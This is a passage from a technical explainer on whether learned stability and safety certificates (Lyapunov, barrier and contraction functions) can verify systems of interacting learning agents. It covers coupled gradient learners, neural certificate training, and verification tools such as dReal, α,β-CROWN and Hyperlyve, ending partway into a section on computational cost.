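# Can learned stability certificates verify systems of interacting learning agents?

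## What a certificate proves, and what changes when agents learn

Control theory studies how to make a changing system behave as intended, such as keeping an aircraft on its heading or a power grid at its frequency. One of its main proof tools is the certificate, a function of the system's state. If the function has certain properties everywhere in a region, the system is proven stable or safe there. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the best-known kind in 1892. An engineer who has a certificate does not have to solve the equations of motion or simulate every starting point, because an inequality that holds at every state covers all the trajectories.

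Finding a certificate used to take physical insight and some luck. Since about 2018, researchers have trained neural networks to find certificates and checked the results with automated verifiers. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys this work. The standard theory assumes that agents follow fixed rules, but in a fleet of robots or a market of pricing programs, several agents may affect one another and keep learning while they operate. It is harder to determine how far certificates extend to such systems, even with only two learners that each adjust one number.

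### Stability and safety

A dynamical system has a state $x$, the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, and a rule for how that state changes. In continuous time the rule is a differential equation, $\dot x = f(x,u)$, where the dot means rate of change and $u$ is the control input. An agent chooses $u$ using its policy $\pi$, a rule that turns states into actions. Here the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters. Substituting $u = \pi(x)$ gives the closed-loop system $\dot x = f(x,\pi(x))$, or $\dot x = f(x)$ for short. An equilibrium is a state $x^*$ with $f(x^*) = 0$, so a system that starts there stays there.

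An equilibrium $x^*$ is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay within any chosen distance of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if nearby trajectories also converge to it. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable but not asymptotically stable, because after a small push it keeps swinging slightly forever. Friction makes it asymptotically stable. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. Exponential stability is stronger than asymptotic stability, and requires the distance to $x^*$ at time $t$ to be at most $Ce^{-\lambda t}$ times the initial distance, for some positive constants $C$ and $\lambda$.

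Safety, unlike stability, means that no trajectory from a permitted starting state ever enters a set of forbidden states. The usual proof is to find a forward-invariant set, meaning one that no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves, that contains every permitted starting state and no forbidden ones. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the notion to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs. In that tradition, safety requires that bad things never happen and "liveness" requires that good things eventually do, so asymptotic stability counts as a kind of liveness. Neither safety nor stability implies the other. A car can converge on its parking space but hit a wall on the way, and a satellite can orbit forever at a safe height without converging to any state.

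### Three certificates and their inequalities

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes all certificates as functions that meet the algebraic requirements of a proof rule. If such a function exists, the system has the property being verified. The converse generally doesn't hold, so failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the system lacks the property.

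A Lyapunov function certifies stability. It is a smooth function $V$ with

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \dot V(x) = \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) < 0 \quad \text{for } x \neq x^*.$$

Since $V$ never rises along a trajectory, a trajectory that starts in a bounded sublevel set $\{x : V(x) \le c\}$ cannot leave it, and small sublevel sets hold it close to $x^*$. Since $V$ falls strictly everywhere else and cannot go below zero, it has to approach zero, which is its value at $x^*$ and nowhere else. (If $\dot V \le 0$ is all that holds, the first sentence survives and the second does not, which leaves plain stability.)

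A certificate's guarantee depends on the region where its inequality holds. Take $\dot x = -x + x^3$ with $V = \tfrac12 x^2$. Then $\dot V = -x^2(1 - x^2)$, which is negative for $0 < |x| < 1$ and positive for $|x| > 1$, so $V$ certifies convergence to zero from anywhere strictly between $-1$ and $1$. Trajectories that start at $\pm 1$ stay there, and those that start farther out run off to infinity, so the certified region is the whole region of attraction in this example. In general, it may be much smaller.

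For safety the corresponding object is a barrier function $h$, whose sign marks out the safe set. Authors disagree about the sign: Ames and colleagues put the safe set where $h \ge 0$, while Dawson and colleagues put it where $h \le 0$ to bring out the parallel with Lyapunov functions. From here on, $h \ge 0$ means safe. The condition is

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, for instance $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with $\gamma > 0$. At the edge of the safe set $h = 0$, so the condition becomes $\dot h \ge 0$ and the trajectory cannot cross outward. Inside the set $h$ may fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero; with $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ it never drops below $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$.

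The argument at the edge is a theorem that Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s, and it needs the gradient of $h$ not to vanish there. Requiring $\dot h \ge 0$ on the whole safe set would also keep the system safe, without any need for $\alpha$, but it would trap the system inside every smaller set $\{h \ge c\}$, so the system could never move closer to the edge than it started. The looser inequality with $\alpha$ forbids only crossing the edge. Ames and colleagues report that for a compact safe set, under the same gradient condition, this inequality is necessary as well as sufficient, and few proof rules are both.

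The third certificate compares trajectories with each other and needs no equilibrium. A contraction metric assigns to each state a positive-definite matrix $M(x)$, which measures the squared length of a tiny displacement $\delta x$ as $\delta x^\top M \delta x$. Writing $J = \partial f/\partial x$ for the matrix of partial derivatives, the condition is

$$\dot M + MJ + J^\top M \preceq -2\lambda M, \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

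where $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. The left side is exactly what appears when one differentiates $\delta x^\top M \delta x$ along the flow, so the length of every small displacement shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Join any two trajectories by a path of small displacements, and the distance between them shrinks at the same rate.

*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) gives two examples that distinguish contraction from Lyapunov stability. The equation $\dot x = -x + e^t$ is contracting with rate 1, so its solutions converge to one another, yet they all go to infinity. The system $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2$, $\dot x_2 = -x_1^2 - x_2$ has the Lyapunov function $V = \tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, because the cubic terms cancel and leave $\dot V = -2V$. The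 corresponding terms do not cancel when the same function is applied to the displacement between two neighbouring trajectories, so this measure of distance does not prove contraction.

For linear systems $\dot x = Ax$, these distinctions mostly disappear. The origin is exponentially stable if and only if some positive-definite matrix $P$ makes $PA + A^\top P$ negative definite. In that case $V = x^\top P x$ is a Lyapunov function, and $P$ is also a contraction metric. An exhaustive search that finds no such $P$ therefore proves that the origin is not exponentially stable.

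### Two coupled equations and three questions

Everything so far took the policy as given. Suppose now that $N$ agents act on a common state and that agent $i$'s policy has parameters $\theta_i$, which the agent adjusts as it goes. The whole system needs two equations:

$$\dot x = f\big(x, \pi_{\theta_1}(x), \dots, \pi_{\theta_N}(x)\big), \qquad \dot\theta_i = g_i(\theta, x) \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,N.$$

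The equation for $x$ gives the state dynamics, which describe how the physical or task state changes under the current policies. The equation for $\theta = (\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N)$ gives the learning dynamics, which describe how the parameters change as all the agents learn at once. Typically $g_i$ is the negative gradient of agent $i$'s own loss. Real learners take discrete steps on noisy data, and the smooth equation describes the limit of small steps.

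Each equation depends on the other. *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* (2026) describes this loop for a single controller, where the parameters determine which states the system visits, those states determine the learning update, and the update changes the parameters. Having several agents adds another loop, because each $g_i$ may depend on every agent's parameters. In *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances*, Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025) study agents that update their policies while acting on one shared linear system. Each agent faces non-stationarity, meaning that its effective environment changes because the others are learning. The agents start with controllers that already stabilise the undisturbed system and learn only corrections to them, so the analysis takes stability as an assumption.

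People ask three quite different things about this pair of equations, and much confusion comes from running them together.

When the agents' policies are fixed ($\dot\theta = 0$), only the state dynamics remain, and the question is whether the policies are stable or safe when they act together. This is the classical problem in a higher dimension, so the three certificates apply unchanged. The main difficulty is the system's size, so *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) replaces the single large function with one Lyapunov function per subsystem and adds conditions under which these functions can be combined.

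Next, let $\theta$ move and ask whether $x$ stays stable or safe all the same. A certificate for each frozen value of $\theta$ does not answer this, and the chain rule shows why. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, take a function $V(x,\theta)$ that decays at rate $\gamma$ whenever $\theta$ stands still. When $\theta$ moves, a second term appears:

$$\dot V = \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\,f + \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta}\,\dot\theta \;\le\; -\gamma V + L\rho V.$$

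Here $\rho$ bounds the speed of adaptation, and the constant $L$ measures how sensitive $V$ is to adaptation. The state still converges if $\gamma > L\rho$, that is, if the system settles faster than learning disturbs it. The condition is sufficient and conservative, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to bound when a language model makes the decisions. Their formal model also has only one agent in the loop. They note that in a multi-agent architecture, the adaptation rates, delays and switching times in their full condition may belong to different agents, and then no agent can in general verify or enforce stability by itself. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) addresses a version of this problem with discrete updates, where an updated controller must replace a running one without loss of stability.

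The remaining question is whether the parameters $\theta$ converge, cycle or diverge during learning. Here $\theta$ replaces $x$, so a Lyapunov function has to decrease along the path that $\theta$ takes as the agents learn. In *Stability Beyond Minty*, Höhener and Bichler (2026) compute such functions numerically for a learning rule that finds equilibrium prices in a model of competing firms. All the firms in their model share one parameter vector, so the result does not cover firms that adapt independently.

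Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Parameters can cycle forever while a barrier function keeps the state safe, or they can converge to policies that drive the state into an unsafe region.

### Two learners, stable apart and unstable together

The smallest example that shows the trouble has no physical state at all. Two learners each control one parameter, $x$ for one and $y$ for the other, so that $\theta = (x,y)$. (The letter $x$ changes its job here.) Their losses are

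$$\ell_1 = \tfrac12 a x^2 + bxy, \qquad \ell_2 = \tfrac12 a y^2 + bxy,$$

with $a > 0$. The number $a$ is the curvature of each learner's own problem and $b$ is the strength of the coupling. Each learner moves its own parameter down the gradient of its own loss:

$$\dot x = -(ax + by), \qquad \dot y = -(ay + bx).$$

When $y$ is fixed, $x$ converges to its best response, $-by/a$, at rate $a$. The function $V_1 = \tfrac12(x + by/a)^2$ certifies this, since $\dot V_1 = -2aV_1$. By symmetry, $V_2 = \tfrac12(y + bx/a)^2$ certifies convergence for the other learner when $x$ is fixed. Both certificates are valid for every value of $b$, and the convergence rate does not depend on $b$.

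Now let both learn. Adding and subtracting the two equations separates them:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x+y) = -(a+b)(x+y), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(x-y) = -(a-b)(x-y).$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, the sum decays at rate 2.5, while the difference grows at rate 0.5. If the learners start at $x = 0.01$ and $y = -0.01$, the difference grows from 0.02 to about 3 in ten units of time. This happens because each learner overreacts to the other. The best response to any $y$ is $x = -1.5y$, and the best response to that $x$ is $2.25y$. As each learner moves toward its best response, the other reacts by moving too, which pushes the first learner's best response further away.

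A joint certificate has to take in both movements. Try $V = \tfrac12(x^2 + y^2)$:

$$\dot V = x\dot x + y\dot y = -a(x^2 + y^2) - 2bxy \;\le\; -(a - |b|)(x^2 + y^2) = -2(a - |b|)V.$$

The inequality uses $2|xy| \le x^2 + y^2$, which is an equality when $|x| = |y|$, so the bound is the best possible. Hence $V$ certifies asymptotic stability exactly when $|b| < a$. A more complicated function would not certify more cases, because when $|b| > a$ one of the two rates has the wrong sign and no certificate can exist. At $|b| = a$ there is a whole line of equilibria, and the learners stop somewhere on it rather than converging to the origin. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (Nagaraj, 2026) uses the same $V$ for any number of self-adapting models with noise, and its case of two models without noise reduces to this one.

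The two separate certificates fail because neither accounts for the other agent's learning. Let $e_1 = x + by/a$ and $e_2 = y + bx/a$ be the learners' distances from their current best responses, so that $V_1 = \tfrac12 e_1^2$. When $y$ also moves, $\dot V_1 = -ae_1^2 - be_1e_2$. The first term is the one from the separate analysis. The second comes from the other agent's learning, and the certificate for a frozen $y$ does not bound it. The sum $\dot V_1 + \dot V_2$ is negative for all nonzero $(e_1, e_2)$ only if $|b| < a$, which is the joint condition. The separate functions can therefore contribute to a joint proof, but only together with a bound on the coupling, which neither of them provides.

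The origin is a Nash equilibrium for every $b$, because neither learner can lower its loss by changing only its own parameter. Learning is therefore not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) proved in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that some Nash equilibria are saddle points of the learning dynamics, and that gradient learners with random starting points almost surely do not converge to them. In the example with $b = 1.5$, the learners reach the origin only if they start exactly on the line $x = y$.

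When $|b| > a$, slowing one learner down does not stabilize the system. If the second learner's rate is $\tau$ times the first's, the determinant of the system's matrix is $\tau(a^2 - b^2)$, which is negative for every positive $\tau$, and a negative determinant means that deviations grow along one direction. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) shows that in any two-player game where each player controls a single number, a Nash equilibrium that is stable for one ratio of learning rates is stable for every ratio. This result fails when the players control vectors, and the ratio can then decide whether the equilibrium is stable.

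The kind of coupling matters as well as its size. If we flip one sign, so that the second learner's loss is $\tfrac12 ay^2 - bxy$, the cross terms in $\dot V$ cancel, $\dot V = -2aV$, and the pair spirals into the origin whatever $b$ is. (In discrete steps, the spiral converges only if the step size is below $2a/(a^2+b^2)$, about 0.62 for the numbers above.) The original pair is a potential game, in which both learners in effect descend one common function, $\tfrac12 ax^2 + bxy + \tfrac12 ay^2$, which is a saddle when $|b| > a$. The flipped pair has the learning dynamics of a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain. In a companion paper with the same main title, on players who control vectors, Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) proved that every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is stable under gradient learning. Conflict of interest therefore doesn't explain the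 instability of the original pair, whose learners descend a common function.

The failure does not depend on learning either. Suppose two agents with fixed policies share the state $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u^1_t + u^2_t$, and each applies $u = -1.2x$. Either agent alone would bring the state to zero in one step, but together they produce $x_{t+1} = -1.2x_t$, whose magnitude grows without limit. Barakat and colleagues accordingly assume joint stability as well as the stability of each agent when they sharpen their bounds for agents on a shared linear system.

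In *Information-Induced Conservatism Frontier of Distributed Stability Certificates*, Peng and Liu (2026) proved a limit on any method that works from the separate reports. A certificate is sound if it never overstates the margin by which a system is stable. The best sound certificate that uses only a given report equals the smallest margin among all the systems that could have produced that report. In the two-learner example, the true margin is $a - |b|$. If each learner reports only its own curvature, $a = 1$, the report is the same for $b = 0.5$, where the pair converges, and for $b = 1.5$, where it does not, so no sound method can certify the stable pair. If the report also shows that $|b|$ is at most 0.4, the best certified margin is 0.6.

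## Training a neural certificate and proving it correct

A simple quadratic certified the two-learner example, but many stable systems have no certificate that simple. Consider

$$\dot x = -x + xy, \qquad \dot y = -y.$$

The second equation makes $y$ decay to zero whatever $x$ does. Once $y$ is below 1, $x$ shrinks too, so every trajectory ends at the origin. Before that, $x$ can grow a lot, so $V = x^2 + y^2$ fails as a certificate. Its derivative is $\dot V = -2x^2 + 2x^2y - 2y^2$, which equals $-18 + 36 - 8 = +10$ at the point $(3, 2)$.

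Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use this system as a test case. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo had proved in 2011 that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. The obstacle is the speed at which $x$ grows. A trajectory that starts at $(1, y_0)$ with $y_0 > 1$ crosses the height $y = 1$ at $x = e^{y_0 - 1}/y_0$. From $(1, 10)$ it passes through about $(810, 1)$, and from $(1, 20)$ through about $(8.9\text{ million}, 1)$. A Lyapunov function must be lower at the crossing than at the start. But as $y_0$ increases, a polynomial grows no faster than a power of $y_0$ at the starting points and exponentially at the crossings. (A polynomial that happens not to depend on $x$ at height 1 escapes this argument, but the same argument at another height rules it out.)

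A logarithm grows slowly enough. Take $V = \ln(1 + x^2) + y^2$ and write $s = x^2/(1+x^2)$, which lies between 0 and 1. Then

$$\dot V = -2\,(s - sy + y^2).$$

The bracket is a quadratic in $y$ with discriminant $s^2 - 4s$. This is negative for $0 < s < 1$, so the bracket is positive. When $s = 0$ the bracket is $y^2$, which vanishes only at the origin. At $(3, 2)$ the derivative is now $-6.2$.

Polynomials do work on a bounded region. If $|x| \le 10$, the function $x^2 + 26y^2$ decreases along trajectories everywhere except at the origin. But the weights must become more unequal as the region grows. For $|x| \le R$, a quadratic certificate has to weight $y^2$ more than $R^2/4$ times as heavily as $x^2$, which is more than 2,500 times as heavily at $R = 100$.

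Someone who knows the logarithm trick can write this certificate down, but nobody knows a similar trick for a robot arm with a neural controller. Researchers instead search a class of functions flexible enough to contain a certificate. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, proved that, for a wide family of systems, suitably built neural networks include valid Lyapunov functions on sets that together fill the whole region of attraction. The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but not that training will find it.

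### The loss and the counterexample loop

From here $x$ stands for the whole state. A network $V$ maps a state to one number, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss with one term for each Lyapunov condition. Yarbrough and colleagues use a standard form:

$$L = c_1 V(0)^2 + \frac{c_2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \phi\big(-V(x_i)\big) + \frac{c_3}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \phi\big(\nabla V(x_i)\cdot f(x_i)\big).$$

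The points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are sampled states, and the equilibrium is at 0. The $c_1$ term penalizes a nonzero $V(0)$, the $c_2$ term penalizes samples where $V$ is negative, and the $c_3$ term penalizes samples where $V$ increases along the motion.

The simplest choice for $\phi$ is $\phi(z) = \max(0, z)$, which is positive only when a condition is violated. However, a function $V$ that is zero everywhere then has zero loss. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoid this by requiring a margin, so that a sample counts as satisfied only if $V$ exceeds some $\varepsilon > 0$ and the derivative lies below a negative threshold. Yarbrough and colleagues instead use the smooth function $\phi(z) = \tfrac18\ln(1 + e^{8z})$. Its value is still about 0.087 at $z = 0$, so training pushes barely satisfied samples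 further from violation.

Some requirements are easier to build into the network than to achieve by training. A network with ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, z)$, is continuous and piecewise linear, so if its only minimum is at the origin, it must have a corner there. Yarbrough and colleagues therefore fix the first layer's offsets at zero, which makes all of that layer's creases pass through the origin. After every round of training, they also shift the output so that $V(0) = 0$ exactly.

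Wei and colleagues train the controller along with the certificate, starting both from the solution for a linearized model. They add two loss terms, one that raises $V$ along the edge of the region and one that makes it more uniform there. A convergence guarantee covers only a sublevel set of $V$ that fits inside the region, and high, uniform values along the edge allow that set to be larger.

After training, $V$ is a candidate certificate: it fits the sampled points, and nobody has proved anything about the rest. The usual next step is a loop between a learner and a verifier, which the literature calls counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

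1. The learner trains $V$ on the current set of states.
2. The verifier looks for a state anywhere in the region that breaks one of the conditions.
3. If it finds such states, the learner adds them to the training set and trains again.
4. If it proves that there are none, the loop ends with a certificate.

In Yarbrough and colleagues' version, an optimizer first moves each point that violates the decrease condition to the nearby point where the violation is largest, to give the learner the strongest signal. One early candidate for the system above had eight units, which cut the box $[-10, 10]^2$ into 16 pieces, ten of which contained violations.

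The counterexample loop often works, but it isn't guaranteed to end, and a network it produces may still be hard to verify. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called certified training. The verifier computes a guaranteed bound on the worst violation in each small box of states, and the learner reduces that bound directly by gradient descent. On a planar model of a quadrotor drone, verifying the resulting network took a fifth as long as verifying one from the counterexample loop.

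Other work relaxes the condition that the learned function must meet. In discrete time, an ordinary Lyapunov function has to decrease at every step, which is more than stability needs. For example, let $x_{t+1} = 2y_t$ and $y_{t+1} = 0.1x_t$. Starting from $(0, 1)$, the function $x^2 + y^2$ rises from 1 to 4 and then drops to 0.04, and from any start, two steps multiply it by 0.04. Generalized Lyapunov functions need only decrease on a weighted average over several steps. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (NeurIPS 2025) used them to certify policies trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for reward. More functions meet this condition, but verification has to cover several steps of the system, which makes each check harder.

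The candidate can also be a formula instead of a network. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, where needed, for the controller. Either automated solvers or the proof assistant Lean, a program whose small core checks every step of a proof, then checks each condition. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the language model, which proposes again. The system verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark problems in stability and safety, 17 percentage points more than with a single proposal and no feedback. The language model's errors don't affect soundness, because the checker accepts only what it has proved.

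### Why a zero loss proves nothing between samples

For the one-dimensional system $\dot x = -x(x-1)^2$ with $V = \tfrac12x^2$, the derivative $\dot V = -x^2(x-1)^2$ is negative everywhere except at 0 and 1, where it is zero. A random sample hits neither point, so the loss with $\phi(z) = \max(0,z)$ is zero for any number of samples. But $x = 1$ is a second equilibrium, and every trajectory that starts above 1 converges to 1 instead of the origin.

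A margin helps a little. If training requires $\dot V \le -\varepsilon V$, the violation widens from a point to an interval of half-width $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ around 1, and a dense sample will find it. Dense sampling takes little compute in one dimension, but in ten dimensions a cube one tenth as wide as the region fills $10^{-10}$ of its volume, and a million uniform samples miss it with probability 99.99%.

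Liu tested a ten-dimensional candidate certificate on just over a million points. About half of them lay in the sublevel set, and all of those satisfied the decrease condition by a clear margin. Another 262,144 points near the origin also satisfied it, and none of the 262,144 points tested on the boundary of the box lay inside the sublevel set. Liu presents this as numerical evidence, not a certificate, because verifying such a function in ten dimensions remains difficult for current tools.

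To prove that $\dot V < 0$ throughout a region by checking individual points, we need a bound on how fast $\dot V$ can change between them. If $\dot V$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and $\dot V < -Kr$ at some state, then $\dot V < 0$ in the ball of radius $r$ around that state. If such balls cover the region, the inequality holds throughout it. The verifiers below differ mainly in how they bound the change, and so in how many pieces of the region they must check.

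### Asking a solver for a counterexample

An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a formula with real-valued variables and determines whether any values make it true. To verify a Lyapunov function, one gives the solver the negation of what one hopes to prove:

$$\text{Is there an } x \text{ in the region, away from 0, with } V(x) \le 0 \ \text{ or } \ \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) \ge 0\,?$$

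An "unsatisfiable" result proves the certificate correct, while a "satisfiable" result comes with a counterexample for the learner. If the solver runs out of time, the check is inconclusive.

Sines, exponentials and the smooth activation functions of neural networks make exact answers hard to get. The solver dReal, which much of this literature uses, therefore relaxes the inequalities by a small amount $\delta$. An answer of "unsatisfiable" still proves that no state satisfies the original formula. An answer of "δ-satisfiable" means only that some state satisfies the relaxed formula, for instance $\nabla V \cdot f \ge -\delta$. Near the equilibrium the true derivative is negative but tiny, so the relaxed formula always has a solution there. This is one reason people exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the check.

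Cao and colleagues describe a safety problem in the plane that none of their four solvers could verify. The barrier function is $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, and its derivative must be positive everywhere on the unit circle. The derivative contains $\cos x_1$, which two of the solvers do not support. A third, dReal, needs finite bounds on the variables, but the problem is set on the whole plane. The fourth, cvc5, reached its 30-second limit. The language model then proved the condition in Lean on its third attempt, using short inequalities to show that the derivative is at least 0.3 on the circle. Of the 81 certificates that the system verified, 22 needed Lean because the solvers alone left them unresolved.

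A solver's running time can rise sharply as a network gets deeper. Wei and colleagues used the solver dReal to try to prove that learned functions for an inverted pendulum, which has only two state variables, were positive. dReal took 0.06 seconds with a two-layer network and 55 seconds with three layers, and it did not finish within an hour with four.

### Bounding the inequality box by box

The verifier α,β-CROWN computes guaranteed bounds on a function over a box of states, and splits the box if the bounds are too loose. The opening example shows the idea in miniature. There the certificate needs

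$$g = s - sy + y^2 > 0.$$

On the box where $s$ lies between $\tfrac12$ and 1 and $y$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds each term of $g$ separately. The terms $s$, $-sy$ and $y^2$ are at least $\tfrac12$, $-1$ and 0, so $g \ge -\tfrac12$. This bound is true but too loose to be useful, because $-sy$ reaches $-1$ only when $y = 1$, where $y^2$ is 1, not 0.

Splitting the range of $y$ fixes this. Two rounds of halving give four boxes, three of which have positive bounds. The box with $y$ between 0.5 and 0.75 has a bound of exactly zero, so it needs another split. Both halves then pass, which completes the proof with five boxes. This method, branch-and-bound, consists of bounding every box, discarding those that pass, splitting the rest and repeating.

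Better bounds need fewer boxes. Since $s \le 1$, we have $-sy \ge -y$ on this box, and since $(y - \tfrac12)^2 \ge 0$, we have $y^2 \ge y - \tfrac14$. Adding these linear bounds gives

$$g \ge s - y + y - \tfrac14 = s - \tfrac14 \ge \tfrac14,$$

and the original box passes without any splitting. The two occurrences of $y$ cancel, which they could not do when each term had become a plain number.

α,β-CROWN does the same for every operation in the network, the controller and the dynamics. If the input $z$ of a ReLU unit lies between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$, the line $\tfrac{u}{u-\ell}(z - \ell)$ lies above the unit's output, and any line $az$ with $0 \le a \le 1$ lies below it. When the input cannot change sign, the unit is linear and the bound is exact. As Li and colleagues explain, the verifier starts at the final output and substitutes these lines backward, layer by layer, until it has one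 linear bound in terms of the state. A linear function over a box has its minimum at a corner, which can be found with one line of arithmetic.

One such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at a time. Before running any passes, the tool searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, since finding one makes a proof attempt pointless. If time runs out while some boxes are still unresolved, it reports "unknown". The verifier is therefore sound, but with a time limit it is incomplete, meaning it may fail to accept a true certificate.

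Bound propagation was much faster than the solver dReal when Liu used both to verify Lyapunov functions for two systems. For a model of two coupled electrical machines, dReal took 1,045 seconds with 48 parallel jobs, while bound propagation took 20 seconds on one graphics processor. For a second planar system whose leading terms admit no polynomial Lyapunov function, dReal took 346 seconds and bound propagation took 53.

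Boxes are convenient for a computer to check, but a function that decreases at every point of a box does not prove that every trajectory starting there converges. Trajectories can leave the box, and the certificate puts no condition on what happens outside. In the opening system, $\dot x = +90$ at $(10, 10)$, so a trajectory that starts there leaves $[-10, 10]^2$ at once. With $V = x^2 + 26y^2$, the proof guarantees convergence only from the largest sublevel set inside that box, the ellipse $V \le 100$, which covers about 15% of the box's area.

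Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier check two more careful conditions. First, at each state in the box, either $V$ lies outside a chosen band $c_1 \le V \le c_2$, or $V$ decreases fast enough. Second, wherever the edge of the box meets the set $V \le c_2$, the motion does not point outward. If both hold, every trajectory that starts in the box with $V \le c_2$ stays there and enters the small set $V \le c_1$ in finite time.

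### Enumerating the linear pieces

A ReLU network's creases also divide the region into flat-sided pieces called polytopes, and $V$ is a single linear function on each one. Hyperlyve, the verifier built by Yarbrough and colleagues, lists every polytope and checks each one separately.

This makes both conditions easier to prove. A linear function on a polytope takes its minimum at a vertex, so checking $V$ at the vertices is enough to prove that it is positive. For the decrease condition, the gradient of $V$ is a constant vector $g$ on each polytope, so the inequality becomes $g \cdot f(x) < 0$. This inequality no longer contains the network, so the verifier has to bound only the dynamics, which it does by branch-and-bound as before.

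To list the polytopes, the program starts in one and crosses each of its sides in turn. Crossing a side switches one or more units on or off, and the new pattern of active units identifies the neighbour. The program checks that the neighbour has nonzero volume, records it, and repeats the process until it finds no new polytopes. In a deep network, the next layer divides each first-layer polytope into smaller ones independently of the others, so many processor cores can work in parallel. In the largest listing test, Hyperlyve found 6.4 million eight-dimensional polytopes in under 16 minutes, while the two competing programs had not finished after an hour.

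The main benchmark compares systems that both train a candidate and verify it, with a limit of one hour per run. Fossil 2.0 searches for polynomial candidates and checks them with dReal. LyZNet also uses dReal, and a two-stage method from Li, Zhong, Hu and Zhang (2025) uses α,β-CROWN. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor without a graphics card, but the two-stage method had one. Times are in seconds.

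| System | State variables | Hyperlyve | Fossil 2.0 | LyZNet | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening system, $x$ and $y$ up to ±10 | 2 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 |
| Opening system, $x$ up to ±100 | 2 | 19 | timeout | 175 | timeout |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 11 | 703 | 318 | 595 |
| Lorenz equations (stable setting) | 3 | 43 | timeout | 251 | 425 |
| Two-joint arm with neural controller | 4 | 3,194 | timeout | timeout | error |
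| Epidemic on 4 nodes | 4 | 6.3 | 3.1 | timeout | not run |
| Epidemic on 5 nodes | 5 | 10.3 | 112 | not run | not run |
| Epidemic on 10 nodes | 10 | 77 | timeout | not run | not run |

Fossil's result in the second row fits the arithmetic above. A quadratic certificate exists on the wider box, but its coefficients must differ by a factor of more than 2,500, which may be why the search failed. The comparison is somewhat inexact because the programs use different networks and prove slightly different things. LyZNet and the two-stage method certify a region of attraction. Hyperlyve and Fossil check the inequalities on the whole given box, and Yarbrough and colleagues count all of it as certified volume. For the opening system, this overstates the certified volume because trajectories leave the box.

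In a second test, Yarbrough and colleagues removed the differences in training by giving three verifiers the same trained networks. For the robot arm, Hyperlyve needed 143 seconds, and neither α,β-CROWN nor a newer tool called Vibecheck finished within an hour. For the epidemic model with seven to ten nodes, Hyperlyve took just over 3 seconds and the others again timed out. Vibecheck was faster on the Lorenz equations, taking 8.4 seconds to Hyperlyve's 11.7.

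The epidemic model is the closest thing in this benchmark to a group of interacting agents with fixed rules. Each node $i$, say a town, has an infection level $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and

$$\dot x_i = -\delta_i x_i + (1 - x_i)\,\beta_i \sum_j a_{ij} x_j.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the recovery rate, $\beta_i$ is the infection rate, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if towns $i$ and $j$ are connected and 0 otherwise. Yarbrough and colleagues drew the connections at random and certified that the infection dies out. The box is not a problem in this model because infection levels always stay between 0 and 1.

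This ten-dimensional system is easier to certify than its dimension suggests. Without the factor $(1 - x_i)$, the model is linear, $\dot x = Mx$. The off-diagonal entries of $M$ are never negative, so if $M$ is stable, there are positive weights $w_i$ that make every entry of $w^\top M$ negative. The factor $(1 - x_i)$ only slows infection, so $V = \sum_i w_i x_i$ satisfies $\dot V \le w^\top M x < 0$ whenever anyone is infected. If the linear model is stable, then, a certificate with one linear piece works for any number of towns and can be found with ordinary linear algebra. The trained network for ten nodes had 24 units and only 107 pieces. The result shows that Hyperlyve exploits simple structure very well, but it is weak evidence about ten-dimensional systems whose certificates need many linear pieces. The four-dimensional robot arm, with 3,010 pieces, took forty times as long as the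 ten-node epidemic.

### How the cost grows

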